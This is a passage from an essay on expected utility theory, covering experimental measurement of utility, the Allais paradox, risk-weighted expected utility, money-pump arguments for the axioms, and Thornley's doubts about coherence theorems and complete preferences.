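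These are the same numbers as before, and we would get them again every time we repeated the two questions. But the prediction is wrong, because the agent values a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of C at 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.16, or about 0.46. It values B at 0.49, so it chooses B.

The agent violates independence. It finds C exactly as good as a 40% chance of the best outcome, but when we swap one for the other inside the lottery, the lottery's value to the agent rises from about 0.46 to 0.76², or about 0.58. (Buchak's risk-weighted theory allows rational agents to weight probabilities in this way, so the failed prediction doesn't settle whether the agent is irrational.)

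We could also have discovered the problem by measuring B a second way, with C in place of the worst outcome. The agent is indifferent between B and a gamble with about a 63% chance of the best outcome and a 37% chance of C. Assuming the axioms hold, u(B) = 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 0.4, or about 0.78, but the first method gave 0.7. Mongin (1997), in *Expected Utility Theory*, lists a "utility evaluation effect" among the well-established anomalies for the theory. Researchers found it while trying to estimate people's utility functions, and Mongin notes that theories with weighted probabilities can account for it.

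A violation of completeness can be harder to notice. Suppose an agent takes the gamble if the chance of the best outcome is above 80%, takes B if it is below 60%, and has a preferential gap in between. If we insist on an answer, the agent will pick something, and we will get a utility for B between 0.6 and 0.8 that depends on how it happened to pick. A small improvement can reveal the gap, as it did with the two jobs. If we raise the chance from 70% to 71%, an agent with a gap may still have no preference.

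When an agent's preferences violate continuity, there may be no real number that measures its utility for an outcome. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, describes someone who prefers green socks to red ones but wouldn't give up the slightest chance of immortality to get them. If immortality has utility 1 and red socks have utility 0, the utility of green socks has to be greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number, and no real number meets both conditions. In 1952 Melvin Hausner showed how to represent such preferences with a list of utilities in order of priority, in which the second matters only when two options tie on the first.

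### Early experiments

In early 1949, the statistician Frederick Mosteller and his student Philip Nogee set out to measure the utility of money to ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard. They published the results in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951). Moscati describes the design in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. The experimenters showed each subject a hand from poker dice, such as 66431, and a sum of money. The subject could either decline the bet or roll five dice, winning the money if the roll beat the hand and losing 5 cents if it didn't. The experimenters told the subjects the odds, and the bets were for real money.

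Mosteller and Nogee gave declining a utility of 0 and losing 5 cents a utility of −1. They kept the odds for each hand fixed and varied the prize, because they thought that people understood money better than probabilities. When a subject accepted a bet about half the time, they counted the subject as indifferent. If the chance of beating the hand was one in six, for example, this meant that

1/6 × u(prize) + 5/6 × (−1) = 0,

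so the prize had a utility of 5. Seven hands, the hardest of which a subject would beat about one time in a hundred, gave seven points on each subject's utility curve.

They obtained a curve for everyone except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. The students' curves tended to flatten as the sums grew, which means the students were averse to risk, and the guardsmen's tended to steepen. The Harvard Crimson reported that the students insisted on fair odds while the guardsmen would bet without them. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict choices among more complicated bets involving two hands. They judged the predictions "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct".

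The calculation assumes that the subjects weighted each outcome by its true probability. If they didn't, the curves are wrong in the same way as the 0.7 for B. The guardsmen may have been too hopeful about unlikely wins rather than disproportionately concerned with large sums. *Weak Experimental Verification of the Expected Utility Hypothesis* (1971) recounts that the economist Menahem Yaari argued in 1965, from his own experiments, that such optimism better explains why people accept unfair bets.

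Davidson, Siegel and Suppes had already raised this problem in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955). They pointed out that one could use the same data to calculate people's subjective probabilities instead, by assuming that people value money in proportion to its amount. The experiment also appeared in a 1957 book, *Decision Making*. Davidson, a philosopher, later used decision theory as a model for interpreting speakers.

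Davidson and colleagues also complained that Mosteller and Nogee hadn't systematically tested whether they had an interval scale. If outcomes W, X, Y and Z have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on such a scale, the step from W to X is as large as the step from Y to Z, so the subject should be indifferent between an even chance of W or Z and an even chance of X or Y. Davidson and colleagues argued that someone would have to check a representative sample of such predictions to show that the method measures utility on an interval scale.

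They ran their own experiment at Stanford in 1954 with nineteen male students, who each received $2 to gamble with. To avoid assumptions about probability, they needed an event that the subjects treated as equally likely to happen or not. They made a die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, and confirmed that the subjects didn't care which syllable they bet on. They didn't use a coin because people in pilot studies often preferred to bet on heads.

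The two syllables therefore had equal weight in every bet, and the weights cancelled out. The experimenters assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4 cents and 1 to winning 6 cents. They then looked for a loss c such that an even chance of winning 6 cents or losing c was as good as losing 4 cents for certain. Then 1 + u(c) = −1 + −1, so u(c) = −3. For one subject, c was between 10 and 11 cents. Most of the later choices were between two gambles, so that any pleasure or displeasure in gambling itself would affect both options equally. The experimenters worked outwards in this way to find six sums with utilities of −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, and used further bets to check that these utilities were equally spaced. For example, an even chance of the sums at 1 and −5 should be as good as an even chance of the sums at −1 and −3.

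Fifteen of the nineteen subjects passed the checks, to within the accuracy of the method. Of the four who failed, two were reluctant to gamble with their pay and two were tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically. In the successful measurements, assuming that people value money in proportion to its amount gave a value within the measured range for only 20 of 60 points. When the experimenters measured eight of the subjects again, days or weeks later, the new range overlapped the old one in 42 of 48 comparisons. Four of the six exceptions came from one student, who had some difficulty with English.

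The researchers also used the utility curves of seven subjects to measure how likely each subject thought a four-sided die was to land on a particular face. Five gave consistent answers. For four of those five, the whole range of estimates was below the true probability of 25%. If the researchers had used this die in a standard gamble and assumed that the subjects gave the face a weight of ¼, they would have got the utilities wrong.

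These results are good evidence that some people's choices fit an interval scale, but only for a few small sums of money. Money also makes the task easier, because Davidson and colleagues assumed that subjects would prefer more of it to less, which guarantees transitive preferences among the sums. In *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*, Davidson and Suppes (1956) used classical records as prizes instead of money and tried to measure seven music students' utilities for them. Moscati reports that the students made so many intransitive choices that it was difficult even to rank the records. In 1961 Suppes still thought that such studies were "entirely too fragile in relation to the massive claims sometimes made for utility theory".

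Measured utilities can also depend on the method used to measure them. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) compared asking people to choose between bets with asking them to put a price on each. Some bets offered a good chance of a modest win, and others offered a smaller chance of a larger win. People who chose the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other one. If they prefer more money to less, no utility function fits both responses, because their choices imply that the bet with the better chance has more utility, while their prices imply that it has less.

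This conflict concerns the utilities of whole bets, since Lichtenstein and Slovic didn't construct utility curves for the prizes. Their explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds, whereas a choice between bets has no natural starting point. If that is right, repeating the questions and averaging the answers won't remove the conflict.

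### What the scale does not measure

Suppose an agent passes every check, and we know its utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. We can then work out from these numbers which lotteries it prefers. People may mistakenly infer more from them, partly because "utility" once meant satisfaction.

Mongin reports that economists argued throughout the 1950s about whether differences in utility show how strongly someone prefers one thing to another, and mostly came to reject the inference. Suppose you would rather toss a coin for tea or milk than have coffee for certain. Then u(tea) − u(coffee) is greater than u(coffee) − u(milk) on every scale that fits your preferences. Someone who made the inference would conclude that you prefer tea to coffee more strongly than you prefer coffee to milk.

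To see why, imagine that Anna and Ben are each indifferent between £800 for certain and an even chance of £2,000 or nothing. If nothing has utility 0 and £2,000 has utility 1, then £800 has utility 0.5 for both of them. Anna doesn't mind risk, but the first £800 would please her as much as the next £1,200. Ben dislikes risk, and every extra pound would please him equally, so £800 would please him only 40% as much as £2,000. The standard gamble can't distinguish between them. Measuring strength of preference would require further axioms about it, and Mongin points out that the resulting scale might not match the one derived from lotteries.

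The economist John Harsanyi rejected this conclusion. He thought the utilities measure the true strength of a person's preferences, and his arguments connecting expected utility theory with utilitarianism depend on this. Mongin therefore considers the controversy still open, though he sides with the standard view.

Utility in this sense isn't a measure of welfare either. If you would rather give £1,000 to a charity than keep it, the donation has more utility for you, even if it leaves you worse off. *VNM expected utility theory* observes that you can sacrifice your welfare for other people but can't choose to sacrifice your utility, because your utility function represents all your choices, including those sacrifices.

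The scale also doesn't allow comparisons between agents. If the standard gamble gives an outcome a utility of 0.7 for Anna and 0.4 for Ben, we know where it falls between each person's own best and worst outcomes, but not which of them wants it more. Adding utilities runs into the same problem. Suppose the two of them are choosing a film. The comedy has utility 1 for Anna and 0 for Ben, and the thriller has 0 for Anna and 0.6 for Ben. The comedy has the higher total, but we could multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten without misrepresenting any of his preferences, and then the thriller would have the higher total, 6 to 1.

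One can avoid this by adopting a convention, such as rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same average and spread over some set of outcomes. The same LessWrong essay discusses this as a way of making group decisions, since it would stop one member from always getting their way by reporting enormous numbers. But the essay argues that such a convention distributes decision-making power, not welfare.

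### What measurement leaves open

Fifteen of the Stanford students passed the checks, but this doesn't imply that the other four ought to have chosen differently.

*What Are Axiomatizations Good For?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between using axioms to define "utility" in terms of observable choices and to persuade people to make decisions in a certain way. The standard gamble serves the first purpose, but it gives an agent no reason to satisfy the axioms.

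The procedure also can't predict which agents will satisfy the axioms in future. Davidson and colleagues wanted to detect people's dispositions in some decisions and use them to predict others, and they said explicitly that they weren't trying to explain how people come to have those dispositions. Likewise, the utilities that researchers now fit to language models' choices may help predict what a model will choose next, but not whether systems that nobody has built yet will satisfy the axioms.

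## Using the axioms as advice

On the prescription reading, an agent that violates the axioms ought to change its preferences. This advice needs a separate argument because, as Małecka (2019) points out in *The normative decision theory in economics*, a definition of rationality only tells us which choices to call rational. People who offer the axioms as advice usually give one of two reasons. One is that the axioms are obviously correct, much as the laws of logic are. Buchak develops this comparison by noting that we can use logic to show that someone's beliefs are inconsistent without asking whether any of them is reasonable, and that defenders of the axioms want to do the same for preferences. The other reason is that agents who violate the axioms may be vulnerable to money pumps.

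### The Allais choices

At a 1952 conference in Paris, the economist Maurice Allais presented a choice problem that challenged the claim that the axioms are obvious. It involves four lotteries, with prizes in dollars here (Allais used francs), that pay according to which of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
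| L2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 makes them a millionaire for certain and L2 might leave them with nothing. They also prefer L4 to L3, because they will probably win nothing either way and a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million.

No utility function allows both preferences. If an agent maximizes expected utility and prefers L1 to L2, then

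u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M) + 0.89 u($1M) + 0.01 u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 u($1M) from both sides gives

0.11 u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M) + 0.01 u($0).

If it prefers L4 to L3, then

0.10 u($5M) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1M) + 0.89 u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 u($0) from both sides gives

0.10 u($5M) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1M).

These two preferences contradict each other. If we set u($0) = 0 and u($1M) = 1, the first preference requires u($5M) to be below 1.1 and the second requires it to be above 1.1. So Bernoulli's idea that extra millions matter less to someone who already has one doesn't resolve the contradiction.

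The Allais choices conflict with independence. Let A be $1 million for certain and B a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. L1 gives an 11% chance of A, L2 gives an 11% chance of B, and both pay $1 million the rest of the time. L3 and L4 are the same as L1 and L2, respectively, except that they pay nothing the rest of the time. Under independence, someone who prefers A to B should prefer L3 to L4, and someone who prefers B to A should prefer L2 to L1. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson notes that a person who is indifferent between A and B can make the Allais choices without breaking the axiom in its strict-preference form. Such a person still can't satisfy all four axioms, since no utilities fit both inequalities.

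In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage admitted that he had made the Allais choices when he first saw the lotteries, and that he still found those choices appealing. He then set the lotteries out by ticket number, as in the table. On tickets 12 to 100, L1 pays the same as L2, and L3 pays the same as L4, so those tickets give no reason to choose one lottery over the other in either pair. On tickets 1 to 11, the choice between L1 and L2 is the same as the choice between L3 and L4. Savage still preferred L1, so he switched from L4 to L3, and he felt that he had corrected an error.

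The table shows what independence requires us to ignore, but it is less clear that we should ignore it. L1 attracts people because they cannot end up with nothing, which is a property of the whole lottery and not of any single column. Someone who cares about that guarantee can agree with every entry in the table and still keep both preferences.

Małecka describes other economists who changed their minds. Paul Samuelson fiercely criticised expected utility theory as a description of behaviour, but came to find the independence axiom compelling as a norm and helped persuade Savage to defend it as one. William Baumol opposed the theory until Samuelson and Jacob Marschak convinced him. Careful people can therefore come to accept the axiom after thinking about it, but it was not obvious to all of these economists at first, which makes it unlike the laws of logic.

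### Risk-weighted expected utility

Savage treated his attraction to L4 as a mistake. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Buchak instead proposed a rule on which the Allais choices are rational. It starts from another way of writing expected utility. Put the outcomes in order from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. The agent is sure to get at least the worst. To the utility of the worst outcome, add the size of each further improvement, weighted by the chance of getting at least that much:

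u(x₁) + P(at least x₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + P(at least xₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

This always gives the same number as the usual formula. Buchak changes the calculation by applying a function r to each of these probabilities, where r(0) = 0, r(1) = 1, and r never decreases. The function represents how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better. If r(p) = p, the agent maximizes expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of the improvement's value, so the agent is cautious.

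Take r(p) = p², and let $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The values of the lotteries are then

L1: 1

L2: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901

L3: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

L4: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

The agent prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. An expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities would value L2 at 1.09 and choose it over L1.

Buchak's case for this rule depends on what taking the means to one's ends involves. An agent that knows what each option leads to should choose the one whose outcome it most wants, but an agent that doesn't know has to decide how to weigh a chance of doing very well against a risk of doing badly. Expected utility theory gives everyone the same answer, whereas Buchak thinks agents may reasonably differ. Her agents still never prefer one lottery to another that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility.

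Intuitions about lotteries therefore don't settle the dispute over independence. The axiom's defenders need to show that an agent like Buchak's has some fault besides violating it, and they mainly use money pumps to try to show this.

### What a money pump is evidence of

One could take money pumps as practical warnings. Their force would then depend on how often an agent meets someone offering trades that exploit its preferences, how much it would lose, and how hard those preferences would be to change. An agent that expects to lose a penny once in its lifetime has little reason to change them.

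Most philosophers who use these arguments aim to show that the preferences themselves are irrational, even if nobody ever exploits them. Buchak explains that an agent that falls for a money pump values the same thing differently under different descriptions, since it likes each trade but dislikes the package. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson likewise says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm. He relies on two principles. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. The second is that if some preferences would force you to act irrationally in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because being rational shouldn't depend on luck.

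The word "knowingly" matters because if a trader takes your money by using an offer that only he knew about, you may only have been badly informed. A convincing money pump therefore has to work on an agent that knows in advance every offer it will receive.

### Transitivity

Gustafsson begins with a story, first published in 1955, about a dean with three job contracts to offer. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. You would give up $500 for the next title up, so you prefer A to B and B to C. But $1,000 is too much to give up, even for two steps, so you prefer C to A.

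You hold contract A, and the dean charges a penny per swap (in the story he wants $20). Like the traveller in the taxis, you pay to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, and end up with A again, three cents poorer.

But suppose you know that these three offers are coming, and that the meeting ends as soon as you refuse one. You can then work backwards from the third offer, when you would hold B and would pay a penny for A. So if you accept the second offer, you will end up with A and have paid three cents, and if you refuse it, you will keep C and have paid one. You prefer C, so you will refuse. The first offer therefore amounts to buying C for a penny, and you accept it. You have not been exploited, because you end up with a contract you prefer to the one you had, at a price you were happy to pay.

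This method is called backward induction. You predict your last choice first, then use your predictions about later choices to predict each earlier one. Anyone who reasons this way avoids the standard money pump, so Gustafsson uses a different sequence of offers, which he and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz published in 2020. In this sequence, you again start with A.

1. The dean offers to end the meeting now if you pay him a penny. You would keep A.

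2. If you refuse, he will offer to exchange A for B, free of charge. If you accept, the meeting ends.

3. If you refuse that too, he will offer to exchange A for C, also free of charge.

At the third offer you would take C, because you prefer it to A. So the second offer is a choice between B and C, and you would take B. The first offer is then a choice between having B and having A minus a penny. If you would pay a penny to have A rather than B, you pay. Yet you could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. This is a forcing money pump, because your preferences require you to pay, and you do so because you look ahead.

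The order of the offers also answers a subtler objection, which is that backward induction often depends on what you would do after making a mistake, and if you had just acted irrationally, you might have no reason to trust yourself to act rationally next. An earlier pump, which repeated the offers you refused, was open to this objection. In the new one, the choice that backward induction recommends always ends the meeting. Suppose you could reach the third offer without having made an irrational choice. You would still trust yourself to take C there, so refusing B at the second offer would have been irrational, which contradicts the supposition. So if you reach the second offer rationally, you must accept B, and the same reasoning about the first offer shows that you must pay the penny. If the chain of offers were longer and a slight change in wealth didn't affect your preferences, the dean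 could get more than $1,000,000.

Not every violation of transitivity is a cycle of strict preferences. The coffee drinker prefers one spoonful of sugar to three but can't taste a difference of one spoonful, and so is indifferent in two of the three comparisons. The dean's method therefore fails. Gustafsson can still construct a cycle by using gambles in which a die roll decides how many spoonfuls go into the cup.

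| | Roll 1, 2 or 3 | Roll 4 or 5 | Roll 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | one | three | two |
| Gamble Y | three | two | one |
| Gamble Z | two | one | three |

On a roll of 1, 2 or 3, X gives one spoonful and Y gives three, so X is better. On any other roll, the drinker can't taste the difference between the two. So X is at least as good whatever happens and sometimes better, and the drinker should prefer it to Y. For the same reason, the drinker should prefer Y to Z and Z to X. These preferences form a strict cycle, so a trader can use the three gambles in place of the dean's contracts.

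The argument relies on the premise that you should prefer one gamble to another if it is at least as good on every roll and better on some. Few people would deny this, but the premise is related to independence, and Gustafsson acknowledges that he may seem to be assuming part of what he later wants to prove.

### Independence

Suppose you prefer $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million. But you also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because you might get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. These preferences violate independence, because the second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each.

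Suppose you hold the two-in-three chance of $1 million, which pays out if a die lands on 1, 2, 3 or 4. Before the roll, a trader offers you a different lottery in its place for a penny. If the die lands on 1 to 4, you will toss a coin for $3 million, and otherwise you will get nothing. This is a one-in-three chance of $3 million, so you pay. If the die lands on 1 to 4, you now have an even chance of $3 million, and the trader offers you $1 million instead for another penny, so you pay again. You will have $1 million if the die landed on 1 to 4 and nothing if it didn't, which is what you had to begin with. But you are two cents poorer in the first case and one cent poorer in the second.

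An agent that looks ahead will see that it is going to reverse the first swap and will refuse to pay for it, so Gustafsson again puts the payment first. This time you begin with the die roll and coin toss for $3 million. The trader offers to leave you alone for a penny. If you refuse and the die lands on 1 to 4, he will offer you a free swap of the coin toss for $1 million, and you know that you would accept. Refusing to pay therefore amounts to taking a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and you prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million even if it costs a penny. So you pay, although you could have had the same lottery for free by refusing both offers.

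A similar pump works on the Allais choices. Suppose a coin toss will give you L3 on heads and L2 on tails. Overall, you have a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. After the toss, you would pay two cents to exchange L3 for L4, or L2 for L1. But L4 on heads and L1 on tails gives you the same overall chances. Before the toss, you can see that the later trades will cost you two cents without changing your chances, so you would rather pay a penny now to prevent them. The only extra assumption is that a lottery gets worse if every prize in it shrinks. Gustafsson notes that Buchak accepts a stronger principle, so she can't escape by rejecting this one.

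These pumps exploit agents whose preferences reverse when the lotteries change. Other agents violate independence by becoming indifferent. For example, an agent that ranks lotteries by their worst outcome may prefer the train to the bus, but stop preferring it once both carry a small risk of a night stranded at the station. To extend the pump to this agent, Gustafsson assumes that making one prize worse always makes the lottery worse. Suppose a second train costs slightly more, with the extra due only if it runs, and is still better than the bus. Once all three options carry the risk of being stranded, the cheaper train is better than the more expensive one, and the bus is as good as the cheaper train. By transitivity, the bus is then better than the more expensive train. Without the risk, the more expensive train is better than the bus, so the preference has reversed and the pump works.

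But an agent that only looks at worst outcomes will reject the assumption about prizes. The higher fare doesn't affect its worst outcome, so it is indifferent between the two trains when both carry the risk. One can reasonably call that a defect, but this judgment depends on the assumption about prizes and doesn't require the pump.

### Keeping to a plan

You could avoid paying the dean by deciding at the start to refuse everything and then doing it. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice, in which the agent follows its plan even where it would have chosen differently without one.

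Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives a case in which backward induction does worse. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Like many people in Daniel Ellsberg's experiments, Jaffray's agent dislikes unknown odds. It would rather win $100 if the ball is red than win $100 if the ball is black, even with two extra cents for betting on black. The same goes for yellow. The agent has two options before someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball:

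- It can take a bet now that pays $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. It also gets one cent whatever happens. Whatever the mix of balls, its chance of winning is exactly one in three.

- It can wait for the toss. After heads it chooses between betting on red and betting on black with a two-cent bonus. After tails it chooses between betting on red and betting on yellow with a two-cent bonus.

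If the agent waits, and bets on black after heads and yellow after tails, it will win $100 in the same cases as with the first bet and get an extra cent. But the agent predicts by backward induction that it will bet on red after either result. That would give it a one-in-three chance of $100 without the extra cent, so it takes the first bet, which is a dominated strategy.

A resolute agent waits and carries out its plan, but in doing so it gives up what decision theorists call separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still bring about. Suppose that the first option had paid nothing, and that the alternative to red after tails had been black, not yellow. The best plan would then be to bet on red after either result. So after heads, the resolute agent bets on black in the original problem and on red in this version, even though the bets it can still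 make are identical. Giving up separability can also require more computation, because the agent may have to compare every complete plan instead of solving a long problem one piece at a time.

Jaffray tries to limit that second drawback. He treats the agent at different times as a series of selves that can cooperate. At a minimum, each self could refuse any option that doesn't belong to at least one undominated plan. This stops the agent from paying to return to a position it has already been in, or from paying to avoid information. But selves that each follow a different undominated plan can still carry out a dominated one together. In Jaffray's fuller procedure, the agent assigns various sets of probabilities to events and finds the plan with the highest expected gain for each set, which yields a collection of undominated plans. Working backwards, each self then uses its own preferences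 to choose a continuation that belongs as a whole to one of these plans, and later selves have to follow it. The resulting plan is always undominated.

Jaffray admits it is unclear why the later selves should go along with this. Game theorists recommend backward induction when separate players can't make binding agreements. Jaffray answers that the selves of one agent share some of their interests and can't hide their intentions from each other.

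Gustafsson doesn't think that any form of resolute choice can rescue preferences that violate the axioms. After you have refused the dean's first two offers, as you planned, he offers you C for A. If you still prefer C, all things considered, it is irrational to keep A. You made the plan to avoid paying a penny, but nobody is asking you for a penny any more. If adopting the plan changed your preferences, so that you now prefer A, you escaped by giving up your cyclic preferences, which was the aim of the money-pump argument. And if the plan has made you unable to accept, like Odysseus tied to the mast, you had an option at the start that the original problem didn't include. You might instead say that you care about keeping to your plans, so that "C after breaking a plan" is a different outcome from C. Gustafsson replies that a past decision isn't in itself a reason to care.

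Buchak and others raise a different objection: when the dean makes his first offer, you can't choose the plan of refusing everything, because you can't make your later self carry it out, so paying the penny is the best you can do. Gustafsson agrees that paying is reasonable given your preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves because they prevent you from ending up with the free contract.

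Gustafsson and McClennen disagree about whether we should assess a choice by what it can still achieve or by the plan it belongs to. More money pumps won't settle this, because they agree about what each kind of agent would end up with. The pumps show that an agent is open to a sure loss if it has certain preferences, anticipates its own choices, and decides each time only by what is still possible. It would avoid the loss if it changed its preferences or if it could keep to a plan.

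Jaffray explains that if agents who maximize expected utility update their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the plan that looks best to them at the start still looks best at every later point, so they don't need resolve to stick to it. This is a good practical reason for someone who is bad at keeping resolutions to adopt the axioms, but it doesn't prove that everyone must.

### Continuity

Suppose you prefer two chocolate bars to one, and one to sudden death, but wouldn't accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. This violates continuity. You would presumably also give up a penny to have two bars instead of one. It follows that you would rather lose a penny and have two bars than have two bars with any risk of death.

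If you faced a 10% risk of death and would otherwise get two bars, you would pay a penny to remove the risk. You would also pay a penny to remove a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, a 0.01% risk, and so on, however small the risk became.

A coherent agent would stop paying to remove a risk of death once the risk was small enough. If losing a penny lowers its utility by 1 unit and dying lowers it by 5,000, removing a 0.1% risk of death is worth 5 units, so it should pay the penny. Removing a 0.01% risk is worth only half a unit, so it should keep the penny.

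Bales calls the agent that never stops paying "quasi-exploited". It hasn't suffered a guaranteed loss. If it faced a 0.1% risk of death, it would be a penny poorer in 999 cases out of 1,000, but in the remaining case the penny would have saved its life. Bales therefore concludes that nobody has produced a money pump for continuity.

Gustafsson agrees that his argument here is only "almost" a money pump. It also relies on the principle that you shouldn't pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in your chances. He grants that this principle may be less plausible than the rule against paying for what you could have had for free, but he still finds it compelling. It also rules out the opposite violation, in which someone will pay a fixed amount for any chance of a wonderful outcome, however small.

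One could answer that the difference between living and dying is infinitely large for this agent, so any reduction in the risk is worth a penny. Gustafsson points out that the agent should then be willing to pay any finite sum for the tiniest reduction, which looks fanatical. But he allows that an infinite difference might justify such fanaticism. He presents the argument as compelling only if rational agents have no infinite differences in their preferences, which someone who rejects continuity is unlikely to concede.

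There is also reason to think that no true money pump for continuity exists. An agent could always prefer the lottery with the smaller chance of the worst outcome, break ties by the smaller chance of the second-worst outcome, and so on up the list. Gustafsson notes that, if its ranking of outcomes is complete and transitive, this agent satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, violates continuity, and cannot be led into a sure loss. So even an agent immune to every money pump may not be coherent.

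Gustafsson says in the abstract of his book that he will defend each of the axioms with money-pump arguments. In the introduction, he claims to have compelling money pumps only for completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity, he claims to have an argument that comes close to a compelling money pump.

These arguments also depend on each other. His full case for transitivity assumes completeness, his full case for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and his case for continuity assumes the other three axioms. But the pumps against strict cycles, preference reversals and the Allais choices don't assume completeness. An agent with preferential gaps could therefore accept everything those pumps show, and adjust its preferences to fit, without becoming coherent.

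## Testing completeness, and whether coherence theorems exist

Gustafsson's full case for each of the other axioms assumes completeness, so the coherence argument depends on completeness more than on any other axiom. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the support for completeness is weak. Writers on AI safety often appeal to "coherence theorems", which Thornley takes to be theorems stating that an incoherent agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies. He claims that no such theorems exist, and that money pumps give us little reason to expect advanced AI agents to have complete preferences.

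### Gaps and indifference

Completeness can seem to need no argument, because an agent that is repeatedly offered X or Y has to do something each time. If it always takes the same one, it prefers that one. If it sometimes takes X and sometimes Y, it must be indifferent.

But an agent with a preferential gap between X and Y will also sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. Thornley distinguishes a gap from indifference by sweetening one of the options, as the extra £100 did with the two jobs. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If someone adds a dollar to the egg, you may well still have no preference, even though you would rather have the egg and a dollar than the egg alone.

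This can't happen if you are indifferent and your preferences are transitive. Call the egg A, the egg with a dollar A+, and the album B. You prefer A+ to A. If you are indifferent between A and B, then A is at least as good as B, so A+ is at least as good as B. If B were also at least as good as A+, then A would be at least as good as A+, which it isn't. So you would prefer A+ to B.

You might have an exact preference between the egg and the album and just not have worked it out. The sweetening test can't rule this out, because someone who is unsure what they prefer may hesitate in the same way. But claiming that you do have an exact preference would require evidence about your psychology. The fact that you have to choose something doesn't imply it.

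Preferences with gaps can still have a lot of structure. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau 2006) removes completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty. The remaining axioms yield a set of expected utilities instead of a single one. In a simplified version, the agent has several utility functions and prefers one option to another only when every function ranks it higher. For example, one function might give the egg 10 and the album 8, while another gives the egg 8 and the album 10. If a dollar adds 0.01 on both functions, the agent still prefers neither the egg with a dollar nor the album to the other. If the added money is worth more than 2 on both, the agent prefers the egg with the money to the album. A coherent agent is the special case in which there is only one utility function, up to the choice of zero and unit.

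### The completeness pump

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for completeness in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book. Let A− be the egg minus a dollar. You prefer A to A−, but you have a gap between A and B and between A− and B.

You start with the egg. A trader offers you the album for it. If you accept, he offers to trade the egg back to you for the album plus a dollar. You don't prefer the egg to the album, so you might accept the first offer. You don't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so you might accept the second. You would then have the egg minus a dollar when you could have kept the egg and the dollar, even though you knew from the start which offers were coming.

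But your preferences don't require you to accept either offer. If you refuse the first, you keep the egg, and if you accept it and refuse the second, you keep the album. You don't prefer either of these to the other, and neither is worse than anything else you could have had. So, unlike the dean's final sequence of offers, this isn't a forcing money pump, because it works only if you happen to accept both offers.

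An agent that tossed a fair coin whenever it had a gap would end up with A− a quarter of the time. One such loss might not matter much, but a trader who could repeat the offers would eventually collect a lot of dollars from it. An agent with gaps therefore needs a way to avoid that combination of choices.

### A policy for agents with gaps

Thornley proposes that the agent follow a policy of never choosing an option it strictly disprefers to one it previously turned down. If you gave up the egg for the album, you have turned down A. You prefer A to A−, so you refuse the trader's second offer and keep the album.

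He also argues that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, given three assumptions:

1. The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
2. It knows in advance what trades it will be offered.
3. It can use backward induction.

The policy never forces an agent with transitive preferences and foresight to take the worse of two options. Suppose the agent can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z, and it prefers Y to Z. The policy would force it to take Z only if it had turned down X and preferred X to Y. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer X to Z. It could foresee that going on would get it something worse than X, so it would have taken X. The same reasoning works for longer sequences.

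The assumption about foresight matters because real agents seldom know all their future options. In the discussion of *Let's look for coherence theorems*, an essay that responds to Thornley, a reader imagines someone who turns down her first suitor and finds that every later one is worse. The policy requires her to refuse them all, even if she would rather marry one of them than stay single. Thornley would say that her trouble comes from not knowing who else would propose and is no evidence of a fault in her preferences. This is a fair defence of the preferences, but agents without such foresight would need a more flexible version of the policy.

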